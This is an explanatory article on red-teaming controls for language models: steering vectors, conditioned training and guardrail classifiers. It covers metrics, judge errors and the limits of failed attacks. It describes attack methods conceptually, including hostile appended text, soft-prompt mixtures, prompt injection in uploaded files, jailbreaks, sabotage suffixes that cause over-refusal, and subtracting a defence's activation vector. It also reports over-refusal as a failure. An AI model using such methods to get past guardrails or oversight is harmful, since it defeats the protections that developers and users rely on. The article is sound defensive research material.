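# Adversarial testing of steering, conditioning and guardrails in language models

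## Three ways to control a language model, and what a red team does

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. Companies build chatbots, search tools and writing aids on such models. They rarely want everything a model can produce, so they add some form of control over its behaviour. Red-teaming means attacking a system to find out where it fails, so that its developers can repair it. A red team that tests a form of control checks whether it still works when somebody is trying to undo it.

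Developers can control a language model in three ways. They can steer it by intervening while it runs, or condition it by training it to follow an explicit signal. They can also add a guardrail module, a separate program that blocks unwanted requests and replies without changing the model. The generator is the language model that writes the reply. An overseer is any component, such as a guardrail module, that checks the generator's inputs, outputs or internal activity and can flag or block them.

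A sports equipment shop might have an assistant on its website for orders and returns. A customer will eventually ask it whether a knee brace heals a torn ligament, or how much ibuprofen to take after a marathon. The shop would want the assistant to refer that customer to a doctor or pharmacist, and otherwise to keep handling orders and returns.

### Tokens, layers and activations

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. From the tokens so far it computes a probability for every token that could follow; the software picks one, appends it and starts again. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, write the probability of a whole text x of n tokens as a product of such steps, where the bar means "given":

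p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Nothing in this formula separates the shop's instructions from the customer's question. Both are simply earlier tokens.

A language model processes text through a stack of layers to make its prediction. At each token position, it holds a long list of numbers called activations. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) describes how each layer computes something from this list and adds the result back to it. The running total that passes up through the layers is called the residual stream. In GPT-2-XL, an older model used in the paper, the list has 1,600 entries. Activations are different from weights, which are set in training and stay the same for every customer, because the model computes new activations for every token.

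### Steering

The easiest control is an instruction in the system prompt, the text that a developer places ahead of whatever the customer types. The shop can use it to tell the assistant to refer medical questions elsewhere. This changes only the model's input. Its known weakness is that instructions and data reach the model through the same channel, which NIST (2025), the US standards institute, identifies as the root of many security problems in language model applications. Any extra weight the model gives the shop's instruction over the customer's text comes from training, and customers can write instructions of their own.

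The other kind of steering bypasses the text and alters the activations. At a chosen layer the software replaces the activations h with

h' = h + a·v

where v is a steering vector, a list of numbers as long as h, and a sets the strength. A positive a pushes replies towards a behaviour and a negative a pushes them away from it.

The vector comes from contrasting examples. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, take a multiple-choice question with two answers, one that shows the behaviour and one that shows its opposite. They run the model twice on the same question, once with each answer letter at the end, and record the activations at that letter. Then they subtract the second record from the first and average over all N questions:

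v = (1/N) · Σ [h(question, wanted answer) − h(question, unwanted answer)]

This is the difference of means, since it equals the average of the wanted records minus the average of the unwanted ones. Suppose activations had only two entries, and two pairs of examples gave (3, 1) against (1, 1), and (6, 4) against (4, 4). Each difference is (2, 0), and so is the mean. Pairing the examples cancels the second entry, which tracks something both halves of a pair share, say whether the question is about knees or painkillers. With a = 0.5, an activation of (1, 3) becomes (2, 3).

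For the shop, the wanted answers would refer the customer to a doctor and the unwanted ones would offer a diagnosis. Whoever writes the pairs has to watch for other differences between the two answers. Panickssery and colleagues found that activations always separate by answer letter, so if the referral were always answer A, part of the vector would represent the letter A.

Their results show that the method works, but unevenly. In a version of Llama 2 Chat with 13 billion parameters (weights), the average probability of the answer that matched refusal was 0.78 without steering. It rose to 0.86 when they added the refusal vector and fell to 0.56 when they subtracted it. Subtracting had the larger effect, though the score also had less room to rise than to fall. Adding the vector for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, lowered the score slightly, from 0.63 to 0.60,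 when it should have raised it. Large multipliers also made the writing worse.

A steering vector leaves the weights and the prompt unchanged, but its effects spread because the model computes all later components and tokens from the steered activations (*A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, 2025). In the basic method, the software also adds the same vector whatever the topic, so it pushes the shop's assistant towards doctors even when a customer is asking about a parcel. A vector also takes more preparation than a prompt. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) used 144 model-written examples for each concept they steered by difference of means, whereas prompting needed one sentence.

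### Conditioning

Conditioning sets up the control during training. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, scored each sentence or line of their training text with an automatic judge and put a marker in front of it, "good" if the score cleared a threshold and "bad" otherwise. The model learned to predict text given the marker, and they used the "good" marker when generating text. In a small model of 124 million parameters, the average toxicity score of freely generated text fell from 0.0141 with ordinary training to 0.0011 with conditioning.

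Why should a signal that was there during training differ from an instruction in the prompt? Castillo and colleagues give an argument in terms of probabilities. Let f stand for the kind of text the model is producing. An ordinary model has to infer f from the text so far, and its prediction is an average over the possibilities:

p(next | text) = Σ p(next | text, f) · p(f | text), summed over every f

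Castillo and colleagues write that the belief about f "belongs to whoever writes the context". Suppose the shop's model was trained on service desk transcripts and health forum posts, and that medical advice comes next with probability 0.02 in the transcripts and 0.9 in the posts. If the model gives a 5% probability that the conversation is from the forum, the chance of advice is 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.02, or about 6%. If the customer then writes three paragraphs in the style of a forum post and that probability rises to 70%, the chance of advice rises to about 64%, even though the shop's settings haven't changed.

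A conditioned model receives f as an input, so the second factor disappears from the sum, but the first factor still contains the text. A customer can no longer change which kind of text the model is meant to produce, but can still influence what it writes within that kind. Only experiments can determine how much. How the signal reaches the model also matters. Korbak and colleagues placed their markers in the text itself, whereas Castillo and colleagues send the signal through a separate control channel.

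Conditioning changes the weights, and after that it needs no edits to the activations. It does not remove knowledge, so the shop's model, which was trained on the health forum, could still write a post for it under the other setting of f. However, the shop has to anticipate before training what it will want to control. If it thinks of medical advice only afterwards, and no available signal covers that topic, somebody has to train the model again. Castillo and colleagues call this requirement pre-committing, and they use a large vocabulary of general features to reduce the problem.

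### Guardrail modules

The shop can also run a guardrail module, a second program that reads the customer's message, the assistant's reply, or both. This is often another language model trained as a classifier. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes one built from a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters. The classifier receives a written policy along with the conversation and returns "safe" or "unsafe", listing the violated categories if the result is "unsafe". Because the policy is part of the input, a developer can try new categories without retraining. The shop could write a category for medical advice that allows questions about knee brace sizes but forbids diagnoses and doses.

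Inan and colleagues treat classifying user messages and classifying assistant replies as separate tasks, because users mostly ask for information and assistants mostly supply it. A check on the input judges a question before the generator has answered, so it may turn away a shop customer whom the assistant would have sent to a pharmacist anyway. A check on the output sees the actual reply, but if the text appears word by word, the customer may have read half of it before the check stops it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses both checks. Its output classifier scores the reply at every token and stops it once the score passes a threshold. An improved version of the system refused 0.38 percentage points more of ordinary traffic than the model alone and needed 23.7% more computation to run.

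Other designs evaluate the question and reply together. An overseer can also use a small classifier to read the generator's activations. Papers usually call this classifier a linear probe, but "activation classifier" is less ambiguous because red teams use "probe" to mean something else.

None of these arrangements changes the generator, which is as likely to write medical advice as before. The module only determines whether the customer sees it. If someone gets past the module, the only protection left is whatever other control the generator has, if it has any.

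### What counts as a red-team probe

A red-team probe is an input to a model, or an intervention inside it, that a tester uses to find out whether control fails. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, defines red-teaming as a structured search for harmful capabilities, harmful outputs and threats to infrastructure. *STAR* (2024) adopts this definition and adds that red-teaming differs from innocent use in its intent to elicit undesirable behaviour.

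An ordinary test set uses questions fixed in advance, usually to resemble what users will ask, and produces an average. A red team instead picks inputs that might break the system and changes them in response to what the system does. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had one language model write questions for a chatbot with 280 billion parameters, while a classifier marked the offensive replies. Before the question-writing model was trained for the task, its half a million questions drew offensive replies 3.7% of the time. After it was trained with a reward for offensive replies, the rate passed 40%, with the same chatbot and classifier. In that run, 78% of the questions shared a single word, because the search had settled on one weakness. A percentage from red-teaming thus depends on how well somebody searched, and is not the share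 of ordinary users who will meet the failure.

A typo can be either accidental variation or a red-team probe. In *Adversarial Robustness of Activation Steering in Large Language Models*, Le and Le (2026) worry that a steering vector might stop working unnoticed when users misspell words or rephrase questions. But their experiments search for the small edits that weaken the steering most while keeping the meaning close to the original. A customer who misspells "ligament" has introduced accidental variation, while a tester who tries two hundred misspellings and keeps the one that produces a diagnosis has made a red-team probe, even if the two messages look alike. The tester's result shows that a damaging typo exists, but gives little indication of how often customers will make it.

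### What the attacker wants

An attacker may only want to remove the controlled behaviour from the shop's assistant. This attacker succeeds if the assistant starts giving medical diagnoses, even worthless ones. Castillo and colleagues test for this by appending text to the user's instruction, with the aim of removing the steered concept from the reply. They count it as a failure of control only if the steering disappears and the model remains usable.

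Another attacker wants the forbidden content itself, in this case a specific and correct dose, which is harder to get. Sharma and colleagues asked their red-teamers to get answers to ten prohibited questions from the assistant and compared the detail with that of an unguarded model's answers, so an assistant that stopped refusing but rambled would have earned the red-teamers little.

The third aim is to make the assistant useless through over-refusal, which means refusing or blocking harmless requests. Over-refusal also happens without an attacker. Lin, Mu and colleagues (2024), in *Against The Achilles' Heel*, call it overkill and describe it as a common side effect of safety training, triggered by words that merely look dangerous. Attackers can also cause it deliberately. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, inserted a text of about 30 characters into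 other people's requests and made Llama Guard 3 block over 97% of them. They had full access to the classifier's parameters, and all such success rates depend on what the attacker can see and change. Attackers can also make an assistant useless by slowing it down, which *From Shield to Target* (2026) demonstrates on guardrails that reason at length before they decide.

NIST has broader categories that roughly match these aims: integrity violation, misuse enablement and availability breakdown. It lists privacy compromise as a fourth. Defending against one aim can help an attacker achieve another. A guardrail that blocked every message mentioning a part of the body would stop most people seeking a diagnosis or a dose, but it would also do what the saboteur wants by blocking customers who need to return a knee brace.

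### History

Red-teaming began in US military simulations of the 1960s, which were used to anticipate threats from the Soviet Union, according to *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024). In September 2019, Keskar and colleagues released CTRL, a 1.63-billion-parameter model trained with control codes, which label the source, style or task of a text. In February 2022, Perez and colleagues automated red-teaming by having one model write test questions for another. Korbak and colleagues published work on preference-conditioned pretraining in February 2023. That August, Turner and colleagues presented activation addition, which derives a steering vector from a single pair of prompts. In December, Panickssery and colleagues presented a version that averages over multiple pairs, and Llama Guard came out the same month.

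## How to measure whether control survived an attack

Suppose the shop's developers steer its assistant to send medical questions to a pharmacist, and a red team then tries to undo this. The developers need to measure three things: how strongly the controlled behaviour appears before the attack (the clean score), how strongly it appears under attack (the attacked score), and the quality of the replies under attack. They need to measure quality because an assistant that answers in gibberish gives no diagnoses but is also useless.

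A common way to score steering comes from *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for steering methods. A language model scores each reply 0, 1 or 2 on three scales: whether it expresses the wanted concept, whether it addresses the user's instruction, and whether it is fluent. When *AxBench* asked for a single overall grade instead, the model usually overlooked a missing concept as long as the reply followed the instruction. The fluency scale is needed because a steered model can otherwise score well with fragments that relate to the concept and the instruction but make no sense to a person.

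Castillo and colleagues use this scheme to compare their conditioned model with several steering methods. They pair each concept, a short description such as terms for connections in electrical circuits, with ten unrelated instructions. A well-steered reply has to bring in the concept and still follow the instruction. The appended-text attacks cover 50 concepts, so an average over all of them is based on 500 replies.

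### Retention and level

Retention is the share of the clean score that is left under attack:

retention = attacked score / clean score

In one of the attacks, a language model proposed up to eight hostile texts per concept, and the search kept a proposal only if it lowered the concept score. With difference-of-means steering on Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, the score fell from 0.87 to 0.73, a retention of 84%. The conditioned model's score fell from 1.33 to 1.23, a retention of 92%. The retention figures are similar, but the conditioned model showed the concept far more strongly under attack than the steered model did without an attack.

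The score under attack is also insufficient on its own, because it doesn't show how well steering worked before the attack. Steering by prompt fell from 1.24 to 0.32 on Qwen2.5-3B, losing most of its effect. It ended at a similar score, 0.34, on Pythia-2.8B, an older open model that Castillo and colleagues fine-tuned for conversation, but there it had started at only 0.45.

Retention also has a misplaced zero. Replies from these models score about 0.27 to 0.29 with no steering at all, and that part of the score is not the steering's doing. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, therefore compute retention on the gain over the unsteered model:

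retention of the gain = (attacked − unsteered) / (clean − unsteered)

They use this to study prompts in other languages, but the arithmetic works for attacks too. Applied to the search attack by Castillo and colleagues, it gives the last column here:

| Method and model | Clean score | Attacked score | Retention | Retention of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioned model | 1.33 | 1.23 | 92% | 91% |
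| Difference of means, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.87 | 0.73 | 84% | 76% |
| Prompt, Qwen2.5-3B | 1.24 | 0.32 | 26% | 3% |
| Prompt, Pythia-2.8B | 0.45 | 0.34 | 76% | 35–42% |

Almost none of the prompt's effect on Qwen survived, although a retention of 26% suggests that a quarter of it did. The last column is approximate, because the unsteered scores come from a larger set of 100 concepts that includes these 50. It is also unstable when a method has little steering effect. Two unsteered runs of Pythia scored 0.26 and 0.28, and that difference changes the bottom figure from 42% to 35%. A stricter version would also attack the unsteered model, because a text that discourages a topic probably lowers the unsteered model's score too.

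Retention can exceed 100% even when an attack has not strengthened the steering. In a second attack, Castillo and colleagues trained a language model to write the hostile texts, and retention for prompt steering on Pythia was 110%. The prompt had steered Pythia so weakly that only 6 of the 50 concepts qualified for the calculation. Their average score rose from 1.17 to 1.28, and the 95% interval for their retention was 99% to 123%. Over all 50 concepts, the score rose from 0.44 to 0.51.

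Neither form of retention measures the quality of the replies. When Yang and colleagues switched from English prompts to four other languages, difference-of-means steering on a small Gemma 2 model kept nearly all of its concept gain (0.309 points, compared with 0.314 in English), but the fluency loss grew from 0.26 points to 0.58. The experiment didn't involve an attack, but a red team that recorded only the concept score would miss the same kind of damage.

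### Steered and broken concepts

For the trained attacker, Castillo and colleagues also count individual concepts. They call a concept steered if its concept score is at least 1 and its fluency at least 0.5 before the attack. They call a steered concept broken if the attack lowers the concept score by at least 0.5 while lowering fluency by at most 0.5. The concept and fluency scores, both before and after the attack, are averages over the ten replies for that concept.

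The first threshold removes concepts that the method never really controlled. A concept that starts at 0.4 cannot fall by 0.5, so without this threshold it would count as unbroken whatever the attacker did. The clean fluency threshold removes incoherent replies that happen to contain the right words. The required drop of 0.5 filters out small changes. Over ten replies it amounts to five grade points, so two replies falling from 2 to 0 would not be enough, because they lose only four. The limit on lost fluency keeps an attacker from getting credit for destroying the reply.

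By this count, the trained attacker broke 37 of 39 steered concepts under prompt steering on Qwen and 2 of 37 on the conditioned model. Because the rule uses absolute drops, it gives odd results in borderline cases. It counts a concept that falls from 2.0 to 1.5 as broken but not one that falls from 1.0 to 0.6, although the second ends up much weaker.

An attack can remove the behaviour by wrecking the reply. Suppose it lowers a concept score from 1.4 to 0.2 and fluency from 1.5 to 0.3. Because fluency has dropped by 1.2, the concept does not count as broken, even though its retention is only 14%. Which figure is right depends on the attacker's goal. The attack failed if the goal was a usable assistant without the steering, but succeeded if it was sabotage. Such concepts need a separate column, because counting them with the survivors hides the sabotage.

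The rule also misses some wrecked replies. If fluency starts at 0.6, it can drop to 0.1, which is nearly unreadable, and the concept still counts as broken. A minimum for fluency under attack would fix this. The rule doesn't check instruction-following, so a fluent reply that ignores the question passes as usable. The trained attacker mostly failed to remove the concept from the conditioned model, but it lowered the instruction score from 1.80 to 1.67.

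The gap in the fluency rule probably mattered little in these experiments. After the search attack, no method's average fluency was more than 0.03 below its clean value. Under prompt steering on Qwen, fluency rose from 1.56 to 1.71 as the concept disappeared from the replies.

The opposite problem arises when a method's clean replies are already incoherent. At its highest strength, difference-of-means steering on Pythia had a concept score of 1.11 and a fluency of 0.03, so the judge was finding the concept in incoherent text. The fluency threshold correctly excludes this case, but it applies to averages, which can combine two kinds of bad reply. For example, if five replies have concept 2 and fluency 0, and five have concept 0 and fluency 1, the averages are 1.0 and 0.5. The concept then counts as steered, although no single reply is both on topic and readable.

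Yang and colleagues avoid this by taking the harmonic mean of each reply's three grades, which is zero if any grade is zero. All ten imaginary replies would therefore score zero. *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (2026) uses the same method.

Excluding weak concepts leaves fewer concepts to measure. The share broken is based on 37 concepts for the conditioned model and 6 for difference-of-means steering on Pythia, presumably the ones that were easiest to steer. For another kind of steering vector on Pythia, the attack broke 0 of 5 concepts, which is compatible with a wide range of true rates. Reports therefore need to give the number of steered concepts alongside the share broken.

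### The strength at which a method is attacked

A steering vector has a dial, and each setting gives a different clean score. Castillo and colleagues tried 12 strengths from 0 to 6 and attacked each method at the one with the highest harmonic mean of average concept score C and average fluency F:

H = 2CF / (C + F)

The harmonic mean H stays close to the smaller of the two scores, so a high concept score (C) cannot make up for broken language (a low fluency score, F). On Qwen, difference-of-means steering at strength 2 had C = 0.97 and F = 0.40, which gives H = 0.57. At strength 1.5, the setting used for the attack, C, F and H were all about 0.85.

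Comparing each method at its own best setting makes the result depend on how "best" is defined, and here the definition favored the conditioned model. Its concept score was 0.57 at strength 4, 1.00 at strength 5 and 1.31 at strength 6. The formula selected strength 6, the top of the range, where fluency was 0.97. A developer who required an average fluency of at least 1 would have had to use a lower strength, and the model would have had a lower concept score before the attack. Difference-of-means steering was tested at a modest strength because its fluency collapses early as strength increases. This is a real weakness, but it already shows in the clean results, and the attack results partly repeat it.

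Two smaller effects act in the same direction. Castillo and colleagues chose the strength using the same 50 concepts they then attacked, which slightly inflates the clean score of any method with adjustable strength. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their own procedure is optimistic in a similar way. Prompt steering had only one setting, so it got no such benefit. The formula also leaves out instruction-following, so it doesn't penalize a method that drifts away from the question.

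One remedy is to plot each method's concept score against its side effects at every strength, as Yang and colleagues do. On the two Gemma 2 models they tested, no method that alters activations had a stronger effect than a well-written prompt without causing worse side effects. Some of those methods beat prompting on AxBench scores, which cover fewer side effects. Another remedy is to set a minimum quality. For attacks on activations, Castillo and colleagues report the largest share of the concept that the attacker can remove while fluency stays at or above 80% of its clean value.

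### How far to trust the judge

All these scores depend on grades from a language model judge. To check the judge, Castillo and colleagues had three people grade 150 replies blind. On the concept scale, the judge gave exactly the same grade as a person 60% of the time (correlation r = 0.62), and two people gave the same grade 54% of the time (r = 0.52). The judge therefore agrees with a person about as well as another person does. Agreement between people was itself modest, since random grades in the same proportions would match about 33% of the time.

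The judge did worse on fluency, agreeing with people 42% of the time, while people agreed with each other 59% of the time. Most of its errors were in the same direction. Of the 88 replies that people gave the top grade, the judge gave 73 a 1. Its fluency scores are probably too low, which matters when a rule uses a fixed threshold such as 0.5. Length limits may also cause errors. Castillo and colleagues stop replies at 128 tokens, and a judge could mistake a cut-off reply for a clumsy one. *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* uses a rubric that forbids marking replies down for being cut off.

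Averaging 500 replies reduces random error but doesn't eliminate it. Castillo and colleagues generated new clean replies, meaning replies without any attack, for their different attacks. The conditioned model's clean scores were 1.33, 1.38, 1.30 and 1.36, even though the concepts and strength were the same. The search attack lowered the score by 0.10, barely more than the 0.08 spread among the clean scores. The fall from 1.24 to 0.32 under prompt steering is far too large to be noise, but a ranking based on 92% versus 84% retention deserves much less confidence.

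Averaging does nothing about systematic errors. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, work this out for attack success rates. If α is the true success rate, s the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and f the share of failures that it wrongly marks as successes, then on average

measured rate = s·α + f·(1 − α)

In their example, two systems have the same true rate, 0.5, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. The measured rate is 0.60 for the first system (s = 0.9, f = 0.3) and 0.46 for the second (s = 0.76, f = 0.16). One system looks clearly safer, but the difference comes entirely from the judge's mistakes.

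If s and f are the same for both systems, the judge only shrinks the true gap, multiplying it by s − f. If either differs between the systems, the measured gap can have the opposite sign from the true one. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on exam questions with known answers. In biology, one model was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but two language-model judges scored it 12.7 and 11.5 points below the other, with confidence intervals that excluded zero. In mathematics, the models were practically tied, but both judges reported a gap of about 4 points.

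*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes having people grade a sample of the same replies, estimating s and f from that sample, and solving for α. This correction works only if the error rates hold for the system under test. When Fiedler used one set of error rates for both models, the biology estimate got worse, and one judge's figure came out at 33 points in the wrong direction.

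Attacks make judging harder because they change the kind of text the judge grades. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four safety judges with human labels on 6,642 replies, most of them produced under attack. On a sample balanced between harmful and harmless replies, the judges did only slightly better than chance. People labelled only replies that another automatic judge had flagged as harmful, which left out plain refusals. Those are easy to grade, so accuracy over all replies would be higher. But the flagged replies are the ones an attack success rate counts as successes.

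The same study found that a judge's false alarms can inflate an attack's measured success. One attack tries up to 10,000 variations of a request and counts as successful as soon as the judge flags any reply. In one comparison it appeared to be the strongest attack, but it was the weakest after correction for false alarms. Adding more judges didn't solve the problem, because for several kinds of request they agreed almost unanimously on the wrong verdict.

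Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's errors separately for each system and each attack. Castillo and colleagues had people grade 150 replies, including some from attacked models, but the published agreement figures pool all of them, so they don't show whether the judge is equally reliable on the attacked replies of a conditioned model and of a prompted one. That uncertainty could matter for differences of a tenth of a point, but hardly for the collapse of prompt steering.

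### Over-refusal and harmless tasks

A guardrail that blocks every message has an attack success rate of zero. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a safety index that prevents a model from scoring highest by refusing everything. The index combines how often a model refuses harmful requests with how often it answers harmless requests about the same kind of harm, and gives more weight to the first.

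Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026), in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, also count the refusal of a legitimate request as a failure. They write four versions of one topic and check whether the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises. Their graders rate each request before they see the reply, because the same request looks more malicious when the reply is dangerous than when it is harmless. On 1,849 prompts about cyber misuse, the two best models produced a violation less than 1% of the time. A model could match that rate by refusing every question about computers, so the rate is of little use without a test on legitimate requests.

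A combined index helps rank models, but a developer needs to know both the share of attacks that get through and the share of harmless messages blocked. Suppose the shop gets 10,000 messages a day, 20 of them attacks. One guardrail lets 2% of attacks through and blocks 15% of harmless messages. Another lets 5% through and blocks 0.5%. Compared with the second, the first reduces successful attacks from one a day to about one every two and a half days, but it blocks about 1,500 harmless messages a day instead of 50. Whether that tradeoff is justified depends on how bad a successful attack would be. Both rates have to come from the same guardrail setting, since a stricter threshold usually lets fewer attacks through but blocks more harmless messages.

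For steering, the table should also include performance on ordinary tasks. Yang and colleagues measured knowledge, mathematics, social bias and refusals alongside the concept score, and found that side effects generally grew as steering became stronger. A developer can therefore strengthen the steering to give an attacker more to remove, but this can worsen performance on other tasks, which a table of attack results alone wouldn't show.

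Over-refusal can look like robustness when the test prompts are badly chosen. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful prompts from a published comparison of attacks and found ordinary questions about dating sites among them. They judged that answering the ten prompts on political activity would clearly violate the provider's policy in one case, be borderline in seven and be harmless in two. On such a test, helping with a harmless question raises the attack success rate, so a model that refuses it looks safer.

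## How much a failed attack proves

Suppose a red team spends a week attacking the shop's assistant and never gets a diagnosis out of it. The developers would like to conclude that their control is robust. To reach that conclusion they need five premises:

- The red team had at least as much access as a real attacker would have.
- It adapted its attacks to this particular control.
- It had at least as much time and money as a real attacker would spend.
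- Its trials were independent of one another.
- The judge recognised the successes that occurred.

A successful attack is much easier to interpret than a failed one. If a tester with only a customer's access gets one clear diagnosis from the model, we know the control can fail.

### What the attacker can see and change

At the lowest access level, an attacker, such as a customer using a shop's chatbot, can type anything but sees only the replies. An attacker with a copy of the weights can also compute gradients, which show how a tiny change in each number fed into the model would change the outcome. At the highest level, the attacker can change the activations directly while the model runs. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has all three levels of access.

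Testers who see only a model's replies can miss many effective attacks. According to *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025), human red-teamers often miss unnatural but highly effective inputs that automated attacks with access to the weights find. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from the UK AI Security Institute, Davies (2025) said open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

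If the shop's assistant runs on an open model, a customer can develop an attack on a private copy and paste it into the website. Attacks work less well on a model other than the one they were developed on. Bhatti and Vaddina (2026), in *False Floors*, cite tests in which attacks optimised on open models succeeded less than 2% of the time against three of four frontier models, and 7.7% of the time against the fourth.

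Gradients are only useful for numbers that can change in small steps, and tokens can't: no token lies one per cent of the way from "knee" to "elbow". But before its first layer the model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and an attacker with the weights can feed in lists that belong to no token. Such an input is a soft prompt. One restricted kind allows only mixtures of real tokens. At position i of the attack text, the attacker enters

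mᵢ = wᵢ₁·e₁ + wᵢ₂·e₂ + … + wᵢᵥ·eᵥ

where e₁ to eᵥ are the embeddings of all v tokens in the vocabulary, and the weights w are never negative and add up to 1. Putting the whole weight on one token gives exactly that token's embedding. Every ordinary suffix of, say, 20 tokens is therefore one possible setting of the weights at 20 positions. The mixtures cover all such suffixes, along with countless inputs that nobody could type. If S is the attacked score, it follows that

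lowest S over mixtures ≤ lowest S over real suffixes of the same length

A developer who knew the left-hand value would know that no suffix of that length could push the score any lower. In practice nobody knows it. The search adjusts the weights step by step and stops when small steps no longer help, which can happen far from the lowest point. All it guarantees is

S found by the search ≥ lowest S over mixtures

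The search result and the best real suffix's score are thus both at or above the same unknown number, so neither limits the other. If the clean score is 1.4 and the search gets it down to 1.2, a real suffix that gets it down to 0.5 may still exist. Restarting the search from many places makes this less likely but does not prove a lower bound on the score. Even a perfect search would cover only one suffix length, one place in the prompt and the requests under test. Also, a customer could not type a mixture that breaks the control. These limits also apply to the soft-prompt attacks that Castillo and colleagues ran on their conditioned model.

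### Fixed and adaptive attacks

A fixed attack set is a list of inputs that testers run against every system. It is easy to run and makes systems easy to compare, but developers can train against the patterns in it, deliberately or not. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, measured how much difference this makes. They used two methods to train five open models to treat an adversarial version of a request like the clean version.

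The output version trains the model to answer the adversarial request with the reply it originally gave to the clean one. The activation version, activation consistency training, leaves the reply alone and makes the activations match just before the reply starts. It minimises

Σ ‖h(adversarial request) − h₀(clean request)‖²

where h₀ comes from the original model. The sum runs over all layers and typically about six token positions, which hold the formatting that ends the user's turn and opens the assistant's.

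Shah and colleagues tested these defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model has to process, such as a receipt a customer uploads to the shop. For the adaptive attack, they trained a small language model against each defended model, rewarding it when an injection worked. The attack succeeded on an example if any of its eight attempts worked. The fixed rates in the table are success rates per attempt on the same benchmark.

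| Model | Activation version, fixed | Activation version, adaptive | Output version, fixed | Output version, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.2% | 63.0% | 1.0% | 80.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.7% | 59.3% | 2.5% | 94.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B-it | 2.0% | 96.3% | 3.1% | 98.1% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 34.2% | 49.5% | 17.8% | 42.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 39.3% | 37.0% | 27.6% | 57.4% |

Some of the increase comes from making eight attempts instead of one, but this explains little of it for the first three models. Eight attempts that each succeed 0.7% of the time can break at most 5.6% of the examples, while the adaptive attack broke 59.3%. A developer who had run only the fixed set on Qwen3-8B would have reported both defences as nearly perfect.

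On GPT-OSS-20B, the adaptive attacker did slightly worse against the activation version with eight attempts than the fixed attacks did with one. The attacker had evidently not learned patterns in training that were already on the fixed list. A real attacker would try both kinds of attack, so an attack isn't necessarily strong just because it is adaptive. The two tests also ranked the defences differently on this model, with the output version doing better against fixed attacks and the activation version doing better against adaptive ones.

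The activation version did much better against jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. With 40 attempts per request, the adaptive attacker succeeded on 0 of 100 requests on both Qwen3-8B and Phi-4-reasoning, 1 on GPT-OSS-20B, 14 on Qwen3-1.7B and about a third on Gemma. An attack can fail because it is weak, but the same kind of attacker succeeded on 97% to 100% of requests on the undefended versions of Qwen3-8B and Phi-4-reasoning, so the zeros on those two models are some evidence that the defense works.

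The output version on Phi-4-reasoning had also scored zero against fixed jailbreaks, but the adaptive attacker broke about 15% of the requests. More attempts could explain this rise, since 40 attempts with a 0.4% chance of success each would produce it. But the attacker broke 67% of the 15 requests it had practised on and only 6% of the 85 that were new to it. Testers usually prefer the figure for new requests because it shows whether an attack generalises. However, somebody who wants one particular dose from the shop's assistant can practise on that question, so the higher figure is more relevant to them.

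Access matters for this defence too. Shah and colleagues did not test gradient-based attacks, which they acknowledge may succeed, but they did test changing the activations directly. They used the average difference between the trained and original models' activations at the shared positions as a steering vector. When they subtracted it from the trained Qwen3-8B's activations at high strength, the model complied with most jailbreaks. The effect was only partial on three of the other models. A customer of a hosted service can't do this, but anyone running the model on their own computer can.

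### The attack budget

Red teams stop when they run out of time, so their results can depend on how much time they had. Davies reported that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months, and that testers eventually broke every system they tried. A red team with two hours per model would have broken the earlier models and reported a failed attack on the later ones. The time needed also varied by topic, from 10 minutes for other harmful content to 5 hours for biological misuse. A failed two-hour attack would therefore be some evidence that a model resists jailbreaks for other harmful content, but little evidence that it resists them for biological misuse.

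Professional testers' budgets sometimes shrink, while attackers can keep trying after a model is released. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026) quoted testers who were getting far less time with models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks.

### What zero successes allow

Suppose the red team has enough access, skill and time, and still records no success in n trials. If each trial independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

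(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 failed attempts on the shop's assistant, the true success rate could still be 1%, or one success every five days at 20 attacks a day. Ruling out lower rates takes many more attempts. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* calls scale a major difficulty, since an evaluation may cover only thousands of examples. A model with no failures in 3,000 trials could still have a failure rate of 0.1%, or 1,000 failures a day in a service that handles a million requests daily.

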